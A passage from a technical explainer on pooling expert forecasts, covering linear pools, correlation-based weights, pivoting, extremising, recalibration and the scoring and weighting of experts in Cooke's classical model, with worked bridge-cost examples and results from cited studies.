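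The linear pool has a better 90% interval score than the quantile average, 5.2 against 5.3, but a slightly worse CRPS. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* points out that even when the linear pool is overconfident, the quantile average may be the better forecast because of its shape. In the example, the quantile average always has the shape of a bell curve, as the errors do, while the linear pool is sometimes wide and flat and sometimes narrow. The linear pool is the better choice for a user who cares mainly about the ends of the range, but there is little difference for one who cares about the whole distribution.

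The choice between the rules therefore depends on how overconfident the experts are. In the example, quantile averaging gives the right variance if each expert's variance is 1.5, in which case their 90% intervals contain the cost 85% of the time. The linear pool gives the right variance on average if those intervals contain the cost 76% of the time. Both rules give forecasts that are too wide if the experts' intervals contain the cost more than 85% of the time, and too narrow if they contain it less than 76% of the time.

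These thresholds change with the amount of private information. If the experts have the same information and each gives half the correct variance, their forecasts are identical. Both pooling rules return that forecast unchanged, and its 90% intervals contain the cost 76% of the time. The linear pool can correct overconfidence only when the experts disagree, so a panel with the same evidence and the same overconfidence needs recalibration.

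### The forecast that every rule falls short of

In the example, the ideal forecast given the two experts' combined knowledge is a normal distribution with mean C + X1 + X2 and variance 1. Its CRPS of 0.564 is the lowest in the first table, and none of the three pools comes close. Multiplying the densities gives the same variance but the wrong centre.

An analyst who knew C could reach the ideal by adding the experts' means and subtracting C once. But each expert reports only the sum of C and a private part. If the first expert's mean is 3, the analyst can't tell whether the plans imply a cost of 3 or they imply 0 and the ground is bad.

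Gneiting and Ranjan say that the best realistic target is the distribution of the outcome given the reported forecasts. If C has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the best forecast from the two reports is centred on two-thirds of the sum of the experts' means, with a variance of 1.33. That centre is 4/3 of the average of their means, the adjustment from 3 to 4 described above. As C becomes more variable, the centre approaches the plain average and the variance approaches 1.5. So even an analyst who knew exactly how the experts' evidence was related would lose some information by seeing only the reports.

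In practice, the analyst doesn't know how the evidence is related, and the reported quantiles don't reveal it. Suppose that the plans point to a cost of 10, that the costs of such bridges vary around this with a variance of 3, and that both experts report a normal distribution with mean 11 and variance 2. Three different situations could produce these reports:

| What the experts know | Ideal forecast | 90% interval |
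|---|---|---|
| Both surveyed the same ground | Mean 11, variance 2 | 8.7 to 13.3 |
| One surveyed the ground, the other negotiated wages | Mean 12, variance 1 | 10.4 to 13.6 |
| Each made a separate rough estimate of the total cost | Mean 11.5, variance 1.5 | 9.5 to 13.5 |

In the second case, the ground and wages each add 1 to the cost, making it 12. In the third, each expert estimated 13, with an error variance of 6, and combined that with the record for such bridges to get 11. Combining both estimates with the record gives 11.5. Allard and colleagues' formula multiplies the experts' densities and divides once by their shared starting point. It gives the ideal forecast only in the third case.

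The linear pool, quantile averaging and the logarithmic pool with weights of one half all return a mean of 11 and a variance of 2 in every case, because the two reports are identical. This result is right only if the experts used the same evidence. To do better, the analyst needs something besides the quantiles, such as the experts' reasons, a record of how their errors have been correlated, or an assumption about how much of their evidence overlaps.

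## How can a pool allow for information that experts share?

An analyst can supplement the experts' quantiles with an estimate of how strongly their errors are correlated. Errors are correlated when experts rely on the same faulty data, or when the same future event would surprise them all. Robert Winkler's *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* (1981) shows how to use such an estimate.

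### Pooling with a known correlation

The model treats each expert's mean as the true value plus a normal error. In the simplest version, the experts' stated standard deviations, sA and sB, are accurate, and the analyst knows the correlation ρ between the errors. If the analyst has no other evidence about the quantity, the pooled forecast is normal, with

weight on A = (sB² − ρ sA sB) / (sA² + sB² − 2ρ sA sB),
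variance = sA² sB² (1 − ρ²) / (sA² + sB² − 2ρ sA sB).

B gets the rest of the weight. These weights also minimise the variance of the pooled error. According to Wang and colleagues, Bates and Granger derived them for two point forecasts in 1969, and Newbold and Granger extended them to larger panels in 1974. For the bridge forecasts of A (mean 10, standard deviation 2) and B (mean 16, standard deviation 4), they give:

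| Correlation | Weight on A | Weight on B | Mean | Standard deviation | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 11.2 | 1.8 | 8.3 to 14.1 |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 10.8 | 1.9 | 7.6 to 13.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 6.7 to 13.3 |
| 0.8 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 5.1 to 10.9 |
| 0.9 | 1.57 | −0.57 | 6.6 | 1.5 | 4.1 to 9.0 |

At a correlation of 0, the pooled forecast is the product of the two densities. At 0.5, it is A's forecast alone, and at 0.8, its mean is lower than either expert's.

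The last result follows from the assumptions, though it looks like a mistake. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8 and B's are typically twice as large as A's, then for a given error in A, B's error is on average 1.6 times as large. When both experts are too high, B will usually be further off, so finding B above A suggests that both are too high. The covariance between A's error and the gap is 2.4 and the variance of the gap is 7.2, so a gap of 6 gives an estimate that A is too high by 2.4/7.2 × 6 = 2. At a correlation of 0.5, B's error is on average equal to A's, so the gap gives no information about A's error and B's forecast adds nothing.

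The reasoning is sound if the correlation is known, but if the analyst has guessed it, the answer depends heavily on the guess. Raising the guess from 0.5 to 0.8 shifts the pooled mean by 2, which is A's standard deviation. Correlations of 0 and 0.8 give means 3.2 apart but the same pooled standard deviation of 1.8, so the analyst would be equally confident in either forecast. The result also depends on the experts' stated ranges. If A is overconfident and A's errors are actually as large as B's, the two weights are equal and the mean is 13. The gap of 6 between the experts is some evidence against a high correlation, because it is three times as likely under a correlation of 0 as under 0.8.

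Past questions can be used to estimate the correlation between two experts' errors, but a small set gives a poor estimate. If A's and B's errors on ten calibration questions had a correlation of 0.5, a 90% confidence interval for the true correlation would run from about −0.1 to 0.8, which covers almost everything in the table. A panel of ten experts has 45 such correlations to estimate. This helps explain why Wang and colleagues find that plain averages, which need no estimates, are hard to beat.

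A safer approach is to keep equal weights and use the correlation only to set the width. The centre stays at 13 whatever the correlation, and the variance of the error is (4 + 16 + 16ρ)/4. The standard deviation is therefore 2.2 at a correlation of 0, 2.6 at 0.5 and 3 at 1. The quantile average always has a standard deviation of 3, so it is too wide unless the errors are perfectly correlated.

Correlation also limits how much accuracy a larger panel can add. If n experts are equally accurate and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, their average is as accurate as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent experts. At a correlation of 0.5, five experts are as accurate as 1.7 independent ones, and no panel, however large, is more accurate than two. *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* (Jacobs, 1995) derives such equivalents for several settings, and *Limits for the Precision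 and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows that the value of each additional source can fall rapidly.

An analyst who knows what the experts have read can sometimes calculate the correlation between their errors directly. *Combining Overlapping Information* models dependence that arises from shared evidence. If two engineers each average ten soil tests and share five of them, their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Together they have seen 15 tests, but the average of their estimates is only as precise as a simple average of 13.3 separate tests, because it gives each shared test twice the weight of the others.

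### Asking experts what the others will say

Experts often have a good idea of what their colleagues know. In *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (2019), Palley and Soll propose asking each expert for a forecast and a guess at the average of everyone else's forecasts. Their method, called pivoting, uses the guesses to work out how much of the average forecast comes from shared information.

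Suppose many engineers forecast a bridge's cost. The public plans imply a cost of 10, and the engineers' private evidence averages 18, which is the true cost. Each engineer gives the plans three-quarters of the weight and their own evidence one-quarter, so the forecasts average 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 18 = 12. Adding more engineers wouldn't bring the average closer to 18, because they all rely on the same plans.

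When an engineer guesses the others' average, the plans again get a weight of three-quarters. The other quarter goes to the others' private evidence, which the engineer can't see and expects to average the engineer's own best estimate of the cost. Those estimates average 12, so the guesses average 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 12 = 10.5. The true average is 1.5 higher than the engineers expected, which shows that the private evidence points to a higher cost.

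The analyst then adds a multiple of this gap to the average forecast. For a large crowd, the right multiple is 1/(pw), where p is the share of experts with private evidence and w is the weight they give it. In this example the multiple is 4, which gives 12 + 4 × 1.5 = 18, the true cost. The analyst usually doesn't know p or w, so Palley and Soll suggest a "minimal pivot" with a multiple of 1, the smallest that could be right, which gives 13.5. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, argues for a multiple of 2, which gives 15. Rilling proves that, for a large crowd, 2 is the largest multiple that keeps the forecast's expected squared error no higher than the plain average's, whatever p and w are.

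Rilling compared the methods on twelve experimental data sets, with groups of about 50 to 165 people. The table gives root mean squared errors for five of the data sets. In the coin tasks, people estimated a biased coin's chance of landing heads after seeing some shared tosses.

| Task | Plain average | Minimal pivot | Neutral pivot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calories in pictured food | 419 | 399 | 382 |
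| Prices of pictured groceries | 8.90 | 8.32 | 7.79 |
| Coin, everyone also sees private tosses | 7.53 | 5.34 | 5.29 |
| Coin, some people see private tosses | 12.77 | 10.74 | 9.36 |
| Coin, some people see the same extra tosses | 9.30 | 8.53 | 8.54 |

The neutral pivot beat the plain average in all twelve datasets, and the difference was significant at the 10% level in ten. The best multiple, chosen with hindsight, was above 1 in every dataset, above 2 in nine and above 5 in six, so even the neutral pivot usually corrected too little. The gains were small for forecasts of basketball games. Palley and Soll found that the minimal pivot helped most with coins that were close to fair, and less with coins that nearly always landed the same way.

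Peker's "surprising overshoot" method uses the same two answers but needs no multiple. In the bridge example, an engineer's guess about the others' average exceeds the actual average of 12 only if the engineer's own forecast exceeds the true cost of 18. If 10% of the guesses are above 12, then 10% of the forecasts are above the true cost, so the analyst can find it at the 90th percentile of the forecasts. The method fails if no forecast reaches the truth. The neutral pivot had the lowest error in all but four of Rilling's datasets, and Peker's method had the lowest error in those four.

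Most of this evidence comes from groups much larger than a typical expert panel. In a panel of five, one careless guess can change the forecast a lot, since raising the average guess by 1 lowers the neutral pivot's forecast by 2. Pivoting also gives a single number, so an analyst could use it to move the centre of a pooled range but would need another way to set the width.

### Extremising

Without such extra answers, an analyst can assume that the experts hold separate evidence and make the pooled forecast more confident, an adjustment called extremising. For a yes/no event, this usually means multiplying the log odds by a number greater than 1, which moves the probability away from 50%.

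In an example from Gneiting and Ranjan, two experts see independent signals about an event. The correct pool converts each expert's probability to a quantile of the standard normal distribution, multiplies each quantile by a weight above 1, adds the results, and converts the sum back to a probability. The linear pool can't match this because it never gives a probability more extreme than the more confident expert's.

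How far to extremise depends on how much information the experts share. In the earlier model, a bridge's cost is the sum of C, which both experts know, a private part known only to the first expert, another known only to the second, and noise, each with a variance of 1. Suppose both experts put the chance that the bridge will cost more than average at 70%. Given only these two reports, the right probability is 80%. If C were the same for every bridge, so that all their evidence was private, it would be 93%. If both experts had exactly the same evidence, it would be 70%.

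Multiplying the log odds by 1.7 moves a 70% forecast to 80%, and multiplying them by 3.1 moves it to 93%. An analyst who used 3.1 for experts with identical evidence would forecast 93% for events that happen 70% of the time, and the expected Brier score would worsen from 0.21 to 0.26. Extremising is therefore harmful when the experts have read the same reports, and more so when they are overconfident.

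Pushing a pooled probability away from 50% can also move it in the wrong direction. If two experts with separate evidence both raise a 10% base rate to 25%, their combined forecast should be 50%, as in the earlier example, but pushing 25% away from 50% would lower it. The forecast should instead move away from the experts' common starting point, which the analyst has to know. For a quantity, the equivalent is to move the centre away from the long-run average and narrow the range, as when the ideal pool of the two bridge experts moved from 3 to 4.

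### Recalibrating the pool

An analyst with a record of past pooled forecasts and outcomes can see how wide the pool should have been, whatever caused the error in its width. Gneiting and Ranjan study two corrections to the linear pool that use such a record.

The spread-adjusted linear pool keeps each expert's median but multiplies the spread around it by a factor c before mixing the distributions. If c is 0.78, the standard deviations of A and B fall to 1.6 and 3.1, and the pool's 90% interval narrows from 7.3–21.1 to 8.0–20.0. Adjusting the spread doesn't move the medians closer together, so the pooled variance here can't fall below the 9 that comes from the experts' disagreement.

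The beta-transformed linear pool changes the pooled probabilities instead. If F(x) is the linear pool's cumulative probability at x, the new one is B(F(x)), where B is the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution with parameters α and β. If both equal 1, the linear pool is unchanged. If both equal 1.5, the new 5% quantile is the linear pool's 9.7% quantile, and the bridge's interval becomes 8.1 to 19.4. Unequal parameters can also correct a pool that tends to be too high or too low.

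Gneiting and Ranjan fitted both corrections to one set of outcomes and tested them on another. The simulation had three calibrated experts who shared some information and held some privately. The temperature data were two-day forecasts for Seattle-Tacoma Airport from eight versions of a weather model. The share data were daily returns on the S&P 500, forecast by two models. The table gives average logarithmic scores on the test data, where higher is better.

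| Data | Outcomes used for fitting | Fitted c | Linear pool | Spread-adjusted | Beta-transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 500 | 0.78 | −1.922 | −1.892 | −1.886 |
| Temperature | 500 | 0.77 | −2.010 | −1.961 | −1.960 |
| Share returns | 4,133 | 0.94 | 3.469 | 3.470 | 3.470 |

The improvement for temperature means that the corrected pools gave the actual outcomes about 5% more probability density on average. For share returns, the linear pool was already close to calibrated, so there was little to correct. Gneiting and Ranjan show that calibrated experts need a factor c below 1. They also think that recalibrating each expert before pooling could help if some are much more overconfident than others.

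A fixed correction assumes the pool's faults stay the same. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (Wu and Griffin, 2026) instead updates the correction after every outcome. It compares the beta curve with a spline, a more flexible curve made of several joined pieces. Some versions add a small neural network that adjusts the correction to the shape of the current forecast, so the correction can change before an error appears.

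In their simulations, updating the correction helped when the pool alternated between too wide and too narrow, because a fixed correction averages the two faults and does almost nothing. When the fault was constant, the fixed correction was better because it used the whole record, while the updated corrections kept reacting to noise.

Wu and Griffin also tested the methods on monthly returns for nine currencies against the US dollar from 1990 to 2020, and on quarterly US inflation from 1961 to 2014. The exchange-rate pool, which combined 32 models, was already nearly calibrated. No correction improved its logarithmic score significantly, and some made it significantly worse. Another way of combining the same models gave intervals that were too wide, and recalibration improved its 90% interval score for the yen by about 7%. Forecasts from the inflation pool tended to be too high. Every correction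 made the pool's percentile histogram acceptably flat, and the updated beta curve improved the 95% interval score by about 9%, although the gains in logarithmic score were not significant.

The inflation data also show the risk of fitting many parameters to few outcomes. The fixed spline, with 13 parameters fitted to at most 150 outcomes, lowered the average logarithmic score by 0.045, though not significantly. The fixed beta curve, with two parameters, raised the score by 0.032. But on a shorter test period, both fixed curves did worse than no correction.

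By a rough calculation, even the simplest correction needs many outcomes. If errors are normal, the relative standard error of an estimated spread is about 1/√(2n) for n independent outcomes. With ten outcomes it is 22%, as large as the correction in Gneiting and Ranjan's simulation. Distinguishing a correction of that size from no correction takes about 40 outcomes, and reducing the standard error to 5% takes about 200. Outcomes that depend on the same event, such as several prices during one financial crisis, add less information than independent ones. Data will be scarce for most expert panels, and in that case Gneiting and Ranjan advise using the plain linear pool.

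### Guarding against the worst case

An analyst who has no track record for the experts and doesn't know what information they share can look for the rule with the smallest worst-case regret. A rule's regret is the amount by which its expected squared error exceeds that of someone who knows everything the experts know and how it fits together. Song, Wang and Kong (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Quantile Statistics*, take this approach to combining several experts' intervals into a single number. They assume that the experts report their intervals honestly and that the outcome lies between known limits, scaled to 0 and 1.

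Without further assumptions, no pooling rule is guaranteed to beat ignoring the experts and always answering 0.5. Suppose two people each see one toss of a fair coin, and the outcome is 1 if the tosses differ and 0 if they match (the "exclusive or", or XOR, of the tosses). Together they know the outcome, but each alone thinks 0 and 1 are equally likely and always reports an interval from 0 to 1, so the reports contain no information about the outcome.

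Song and colleagues exclude such cases with a condition called weak substitutes, which requires that a piece of evidence never becomes more valuable as more of the other evidence is known. The value of a piece of evidence is the amount by which it reduces expected squared error. The coin example violates the condition because the first toss is worth nothing and the second is worth 0.25.

Under this condition, the best rule takes the average of the intervals' midpoints and moves it towards the middle of the possible range:

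forecast = 0.5 + η × (average midpoint − 0.5).

The weight η depends on the number of experts, n, and on the intervals' stated probability. If that probability is 1/√n or more, which is 45% for five experts, the forecast is 0.5 regardless of the experts' intervals. The best stated probability for n experts is the α that solves nα²(3 + 2α) = 1. For five experts, α is about 24% and η is then 0.48. If five engineers' 24% intervals had midpoints averaging 14, and the bridge had to cost between 0 and 50, the forecast would be 25 − 0.48 × (25 − 14) = 19.7. If they gave 90% intervals instead, the forecast would be 25 regardless of the midpoints.

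Suppose a yes/no outcome is coded as 1 or 0. An expert who gives the event any probability from just over 5% to 95% has a 90% interval from 0 to 1, so the analyst can't tell strong doubt from strong belief. With a 24% interval, an expert reports "0 to 0" for a probability up to 38%, "1 to 1" for one above 62%, and "0 to 1" in between. Narrower intervals like this one distinguish doubt from belief but make weak evidence look the same as strong evidence.

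This result is a poor reason to stop asking for 90% intervals. The worst cases that set the threshold all have yes/no outcomes, for which an expert can state a probability instead of an interval. For a continuous quantity such as a bridge's cost, A's 90% interval of 6.7 to 13.3 shows where A thinks the cost lies, and most analysts would also ask for a median. The worst cases also use evidence that tells a group nothing until enough of its members combine their pieces, and experts' evidence is rarely like that. Song and colleagues have not tested the rule on data, and they note that other rules may do better in particular situations. Even at the best level for five experts, the guarantee improves only from 0.25 to 0.22. The rule also produces a single number, whereas people ask for a 90% interval mainly to learn how far from that number the outcome could fall.

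## How does the classical model turn test questions into weights?

A panel that meets only once has no record of past forecasts to use for recalibration. Roger Cooke's classical model creates a small record during the study. Besides the target questions, which the client needs answered, the analyst asks every expert calibration questions, usually about ten, from the experts' own field. The analyst knows the answers to these or will soon learn them. The experts' scores on the calibration questions set their weights in a linear pool. Cooke named the model after classical hypothesis testing, which is the basis for its main score.

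### Scoring accuracy

Each expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for every question. These divide the possible values into four ranges. If the expert's probabilities are right, the outcome has a 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% chance of falling in these ranges, from lowest to highest. Suppose two engineers, G and H, answer ten calibration questions. For G, one outcome falls below the 5% quantile, four between that and the median, four between the median and the 95% quantile, and one above the 95% quantile. H's counts in the same order are 3, 2, 2 and 3, so six of the ten outcomes fall outside H's 90% intervals.

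The accuracy score measures how surprising such counts would be if the expert's probabilities were right. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation: Using the Classical Model to Validate Experts' Judgments*, explain the idea using misses alone. An expert whose 90% intervals are correct has a 7% chance of missing three or more outcomes out of ten, a 1% chance of missing four or more, and a 0.2% chance of missing five or more. The classical model applies the same reasoning to all four ranges at once:

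statistic = 2N × [s1 × ln(s1/p1) + … + s4 × ln(s4/p4)].

N is the number of questions, s1 to s4 are the shares of outcomes that fell in each range, and p1 to p4 are 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. The sum in brackets is the relative information between the two sets of shares, which is zero if they match exactly and grows as they diverge. An empty range adds zero to the sum.

For G, the statistic is 20 × 2 × (0.1 × ln 2 + 0.4 × ln 0.889) = 0.89. For H, it is 20 × 2 × (0.3 × ln 6 + 0.2 × ln 0.444) = 15.0.

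If an expert's probabilities are right and the questions are independent, the statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The accuracy score is the p-value, the probability that a variable with that distribution would be at least as large as the observed statistic. It is 0.83 for G and 0.0018 for H. Hanea and Nane report a score on the order of 0.01 for H's counts, but their formula gives 0.0018.

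| Outcomes in the four ranges | Description | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | Two misses, one on each side | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | No misses | 0.55 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | Three misses | 0.31 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | Four misses | 0.10 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | Six misses | 0.0018 |
| 0, 0, 10, 0 | No misses, but every outcome above the median | 0.001 |

G's score is the highest possible with ten questions. A score of 1 would require half an outcome in each outer range, so it needs at least 20 questions. The score also penalises bias. As the last row shows, an expert can capture all ten outcomes and still score lower than H by always guessing too low.

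### Adding information

The information score measures how concentrated an expert's answers are. For each question, it compares the expert's probability for each range with the fraction of the intrinsic range that it covers, r1 to r4:

information = 0.05 × ln(0.05/r1) + 0.45 × ln(0.45/r2) + 0.45 × ln(0.45/r3) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/r4).

This version uses the uniform background measure. If a question's range runs from 0 to 100, quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55. Narrowing them to 42.3, 50 and 57.7 raises the score to 1.38. The analyst averages these scores over all calibration questions.

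An expert's weight is proportional to their accuracy score times their information score, provided that the accuracy score reaches a cut-off. Suppose experts G and H have average information scores of 0.55 and 1.38, and the cut-off is low enough to keep them both.

| | Accuracy | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.456 | 99.5% |
| H | 0.0018 | 1.38 | 0.0025 | 0.5% |

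H would have to be about 460 times as informative as G to get the same weight. That is unrealistic, because information scores within a panel usually differ by a factor of less than three, while accuracy scores can differ by many orders of magnitude. Colson and Cooke describe a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes in which nine experts' accuracy scores ranged from 0.45 down to about one in a billion. Cooke chose an information score that changes slowly so that the product of the two scores would depend mainly on accuracy.

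Sharpness can still make up for a modest difference in accuracy. An expert with an accuracy score of 0.31 needs only 2.7 times G's information to match G's weight.

The CRPS penalizes sharp but inaccurate forecasts less heavily, as one of Cooke's examples shows. Suppose outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One expert spreads probability evenly from 0 to 0.7, and another spreads it evenly from 0.3 to 0.7. Both have an expected CRPS of 0.197, although 30% of outcomes fall outside the wider forecast and 60% fall outside the narrower one.

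### Choosing the cut-off

The theory behind the score requires a cut-off above zero but doesn't fix its value, so the analyst tries each expert's accuracy score as the cut-off. The lowest score keeps everyone, the next drops the least accurate expert, and the highest keeps only the most accurate. Each cut-off produces a different linear pool, which Cooke calls a "decision maker". The analyst scores each pool on the calibration questions as if it were another expert, and keeps the cut-off whose pool has the highest product of accuracy and information.

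*Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* gives the scores from a study in which 11 fisheries experts assessed what Asian carp might do to Lake Erie. Nine had accuracy scores above 0.05. The table lists the five most accurate experts and the equal-weight pool of all 11.

| | Accuracy | Information | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 4 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
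| Expert 5 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| Expert 8 | 0.62 | 1.09 | 0.67 |
| Expert 9 | 0.53 | 1.29 | 0.68 |
| Expert 11 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Equal-weight pool | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.09 |

Optimising the cut-off gave expert 4 all the weight. Experts 8 and 9 had higher products, but the cut-off applies to accuracy alone, so no cut-off could include expert 9 without also including experts 4, 5, 8 and 11.

An analyst could instead choose the weights that give the pool the best score. Cooke and Goossens report in *TU Delft Expert Judgment Data Base* that these weights generally don't reflect how well the individual experts performed. In a study of Dutch office rents, a pool of portfolio managers 1 and 3 would have scored better than manager 1 alone, even though manager 2 was more accurate than manager 3. The classical model doesn't allow the analyst to include manager 3 but skip manager 2, because an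 expert's influence would then look arbitrary and experts might slant their answers to gain more of it.

The weights described so far are global, meaning that an expert's weight is the same on every question. Item weights use the same accuracy score but replace the average information score with the one for the question at hand. Suppose two experts have the same accuracy and average information scores, so their global weights are 50% each. If one answers 30, 50 and 70 on a particular question and the other answers 40, 50 and 60, their information scores are 0.55 and 1.15, and their item weights are 32% and 68%. Experts can reduce their own weight by giving a wide range when they know little. This works only if they recognise when they know little, and Cooke says item weights seem to do better when experts have had more training.

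### In what sense the score is proper

The proper scores described earlier judge one forecast at a time. Cooke objects to adding them up. In his example, an expert gives heads a probability of one half on each of 100 coin tosses. The expert's total score is the same whether the coin lands heads 100 times or 50 times, although 100 heads would show that the expert was badly wrong. In that case, a rival who had predicted heads would still have a better total, so the example shows only that a total score can't reveal a fault by itself.

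The classical model scores the whole set of answers together. Cooke proved that its weights are an asymptotically strictly proper score for average probabilities. Cooke and Goossens explain this with a thought experiment. An expert gives quantiles for many quantities, then learns how the analyst will score them. The expert may keep the values but change the levels attached to them, for example by relabelling the 5% quantiles as 10% quantiles. The expert gets the highest expected weight by choosing the levels that match their real beliefs.

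This holds only in the long run and assumes that the expert regards the questions as independent, so with ten questions it is an approximation. It also concerns whether experts report what they believe, and those beliefs can be wrong. Cooke and Goossens say no theorem shows that the weights beat equal weights. Colson and Cooke (2017) note in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that weighting every expert without optimising the cut-off doesn't meet the proof's conditions.

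### A p-value as a measure of skill

The accuracy score is a p-value, so the same pattern of errors gives a lower score when an expert answers more questions. If H answered 20 questions with the same shares in the four ranges, H's score would fall from 0.0018 to about one in 700,000, although H would be no worse a forecaster. Analysts therefore score everyone on a panel as if they had answered the same number of questions. In the carp study, one expert answered only 11 of the 15 questions, and scoring the others as if they had also answered 11 raised expert 4's score from 0.66 to 0.76.

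Cooke replies that the model uses the p-value only to measure how well the data support the experts' probabilities, not to reject experts. Hanea and Nane advise treating any score above about 0.05 as good and ignoring small differences. In their example, two experts give the same answers to ten questions, except that four of one expert's medians are exactly right. That expert scores 0.39 and the other 0.83, because an outcome equal to the median counts as falling below it.

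This advice is hard to follow while also using the weights, because the weights are proportional to the scores. If the two experts were equally informative, the one with four perfect medians would get less than half the other's weight.

Ten questions also provide little evidence. The expected number of outcomes in each outer range is only 0.5, while a common rule of thumb for such tests is five. Cooke accepts that ten questions can reveal only large differences, but says that these are usual. Of about 320 experts in the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined, only 87 had accuracy scores above 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001.

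Milder overconfidence is much harder to detect, even with more questions. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated experts answering 30 independent questions. Experts whose ranges were half the correct width scored below 0.05 in 96% of cases. Experts whose ranges were 80% of the correct width, so their 90% intervals contained the answer 81% of the time, did so in only 23% of cases.

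Another objection is that the model is tested using its own questions and scores. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that early tests judged the pools by the product of accuracy and information, on the same questions that had set the weights. Colson and Cooke's 2017 study instead set the weights on some of the calibration questions and tested the pools on the rest, which is much fairer but still uses the model's own scores.

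### Weights that rest on one or two people

Optimising the cut-off often leaves very few experts with any weight. According to Cooke and Goossens, one expert got all the weight in 15 of the 45 studies up to 2006. In the 33 later studies, this happened in 15 with global weights and 13 with item weights. The pooled forecast is then one person's range, so it loses the extra width that a linear pool gets from disagreement. The best score on ten questions may also be partly luck.

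Analysts check for this by removing one expert or question at a time and recalculating. In the carp study, expert 4 kept all the weight whichever question the analysts removed. In the Dutch study of office rents, for eight of the 16 questions, removing that question alone changed the pooled forecast about as much as the experts differed from each other.

Defenders reply that an expert with no weight still contributes. Other experts' forecasts may already cover what that expert knows, the report records the expert's reasoning, and the expert's quantiles help set the intrinsic range. Hanea and Nane cite a study of ice sheets in which removing an expert with no weight entirely from the study reduced the pool's accuracy score from 0.7 to 0.3. But that expert affected the score only by changing the range over which the analyst spread the other experts' probabilities, which is a weak reason to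 leave out the expert's own forecast.

Keeping more experts is a better approach. Cooke's alternatives to optimising the cut-off are a fixed value, such as 0.05 or 0.01, or a value low enough to include everyone. Calleo simulated panels of eight experts with 20 calibration questions and measured the average pinball loss on new questions. Optimised weights ranged from 6% better to 1% worse than equal weights, while weights with no cut-off were 16% to 19% better. In these simulations, most of the benefit came from reducing the weight of poor experts, and discarding all but one or two experts lost most of that benefit. However, including everyone removes the formal guarantee that the score is proper.

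### Experts and questions that depend on each other

The classical model scores each expert separately and doesn't account for information they share. If three experts base their answers on the same report and score well, all three get substantial weight, and the report has more influence than it would through one expert. The linear pool limits this problem because, unlike multiplying densities, it doesn't treat three identical forecasts as more precise than one.

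Hanea and Nane describe a defence study in which three experts all had the highest possible accuracy score for 13 questions, 0.93, so no cut-off could separate them. The pool of all three did worse than any of them alone. Removing one expert, whose medians had a 0.55 correlation with another's, restored the pool's score. Hanea and Nane suspect that correlation caused the problem but can't say exactly how.

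The formula also counts each miss as separate evidence, although calibration questions often ask for the same quantity in several regions or years. If one event pushes all the outcomes up, even an expert with the right probabilities may miss many at once.

About 5% of calibrated experts should score below 0.05, but in Calleo's simulations with strongly dependent questions, 14% did with 10 questions and 57% with 50. In a real study of political violence, Calleo estimated that 21 questions carried as much information as about 11 independent ones, or between 8 and 15 under other assumptions.

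Correcting for this raised the experts' scores in that study but left the panel looking poorly calibrated. In the simulations, weights based on corrected scores produced forecasts no better than those from ordinary weights, and sometimes slightly worse. The correction makes it fairer to call an expert miscalibrated, but it is uncertain, because a single set of outcomes can't distinguish a surprise that affected every question from an expert's general bias.

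### Choosing the calibration questions

The weights are useful only if the experts who do well on the calibration questions also do well on the target questions. Cooke and Goossens report that performance on general-knowledge questions doesn't predict performance in an expert's own field, so those questions are a poor choice.

Hanea and Nane prefer test questions that cover the same subject as the target and have answers due soon after the study. If the target is the percentage of unvaccinated children in Europe in 2030, an analyst could ask in November for recent percentages that the World Health Organization will publish in December. The next best choices are unpublished past data on the same subject or future data on a neighbouring one. Past data on a neighbouring subject are a last resort. Analysts had no direct data on a parasite that had just appeared in a new species of oyster, so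 they asked about related parasites and hosts.

In the Great Lakes study, the 13 calibration questions asked about quantities such as the commercial fish catch and spending on sport fishing in 2006, before the official figures came out. The target questions asked for the same quantities in 2025, and for what they would have been in both years if ships had never brought in invasive species. The 2025 forecasts closely resemble the calibration questions, but the hypothetical ones resemble them less and can never be checked against data.

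The test questions should also have the same format as the target questions. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts who were good at stating quantiles tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other.

Nobody can prove that the test questions resemble the target closely enough, because the target's answer is unknown. Cooke and Goossens respond by asking whether an expert who was overconfident and far off on the known answers should have as much influence as one who was accurate and informative. This is a strong argument when the questions are close to the target and the experts' scores differ widely. They say that if no relevant questions exist, the analyst should drop performance weights and pursue another goal, such as surveying opinion in the field.

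A classical model study takes much more work than collecting the experts' answers. *How to conduct a classical model study* (Colson, 2016) lists 13 steps. Seven come before the main elicitation, including finding calibration questions, selecting and training experts, and running a pilot. One or two specialists usually help write and test the questions, and they can't then join the panel.

Hanea and Nane report that Cooke originally recommended individual face-to-face interviews and that workshops take from half a day to three days. The original guidance was eight to ten calibration questions. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 for workshops of at least a day with up to 35 target questions. More questions would separate the experts better but would also tire them.

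### Fitting the weights to past outcomes

With enough past outcomes, an analyst can skip the p-value and use stacking, which finds the weights that would have given the linear pool the best average CRPS or logarithmic score on those outcomes. Because stacking scores the pool as a whole, it can reduce the weight of a forecaster who mostly repeats what others say. The classical model can do this only indirectly, through its cut-off.

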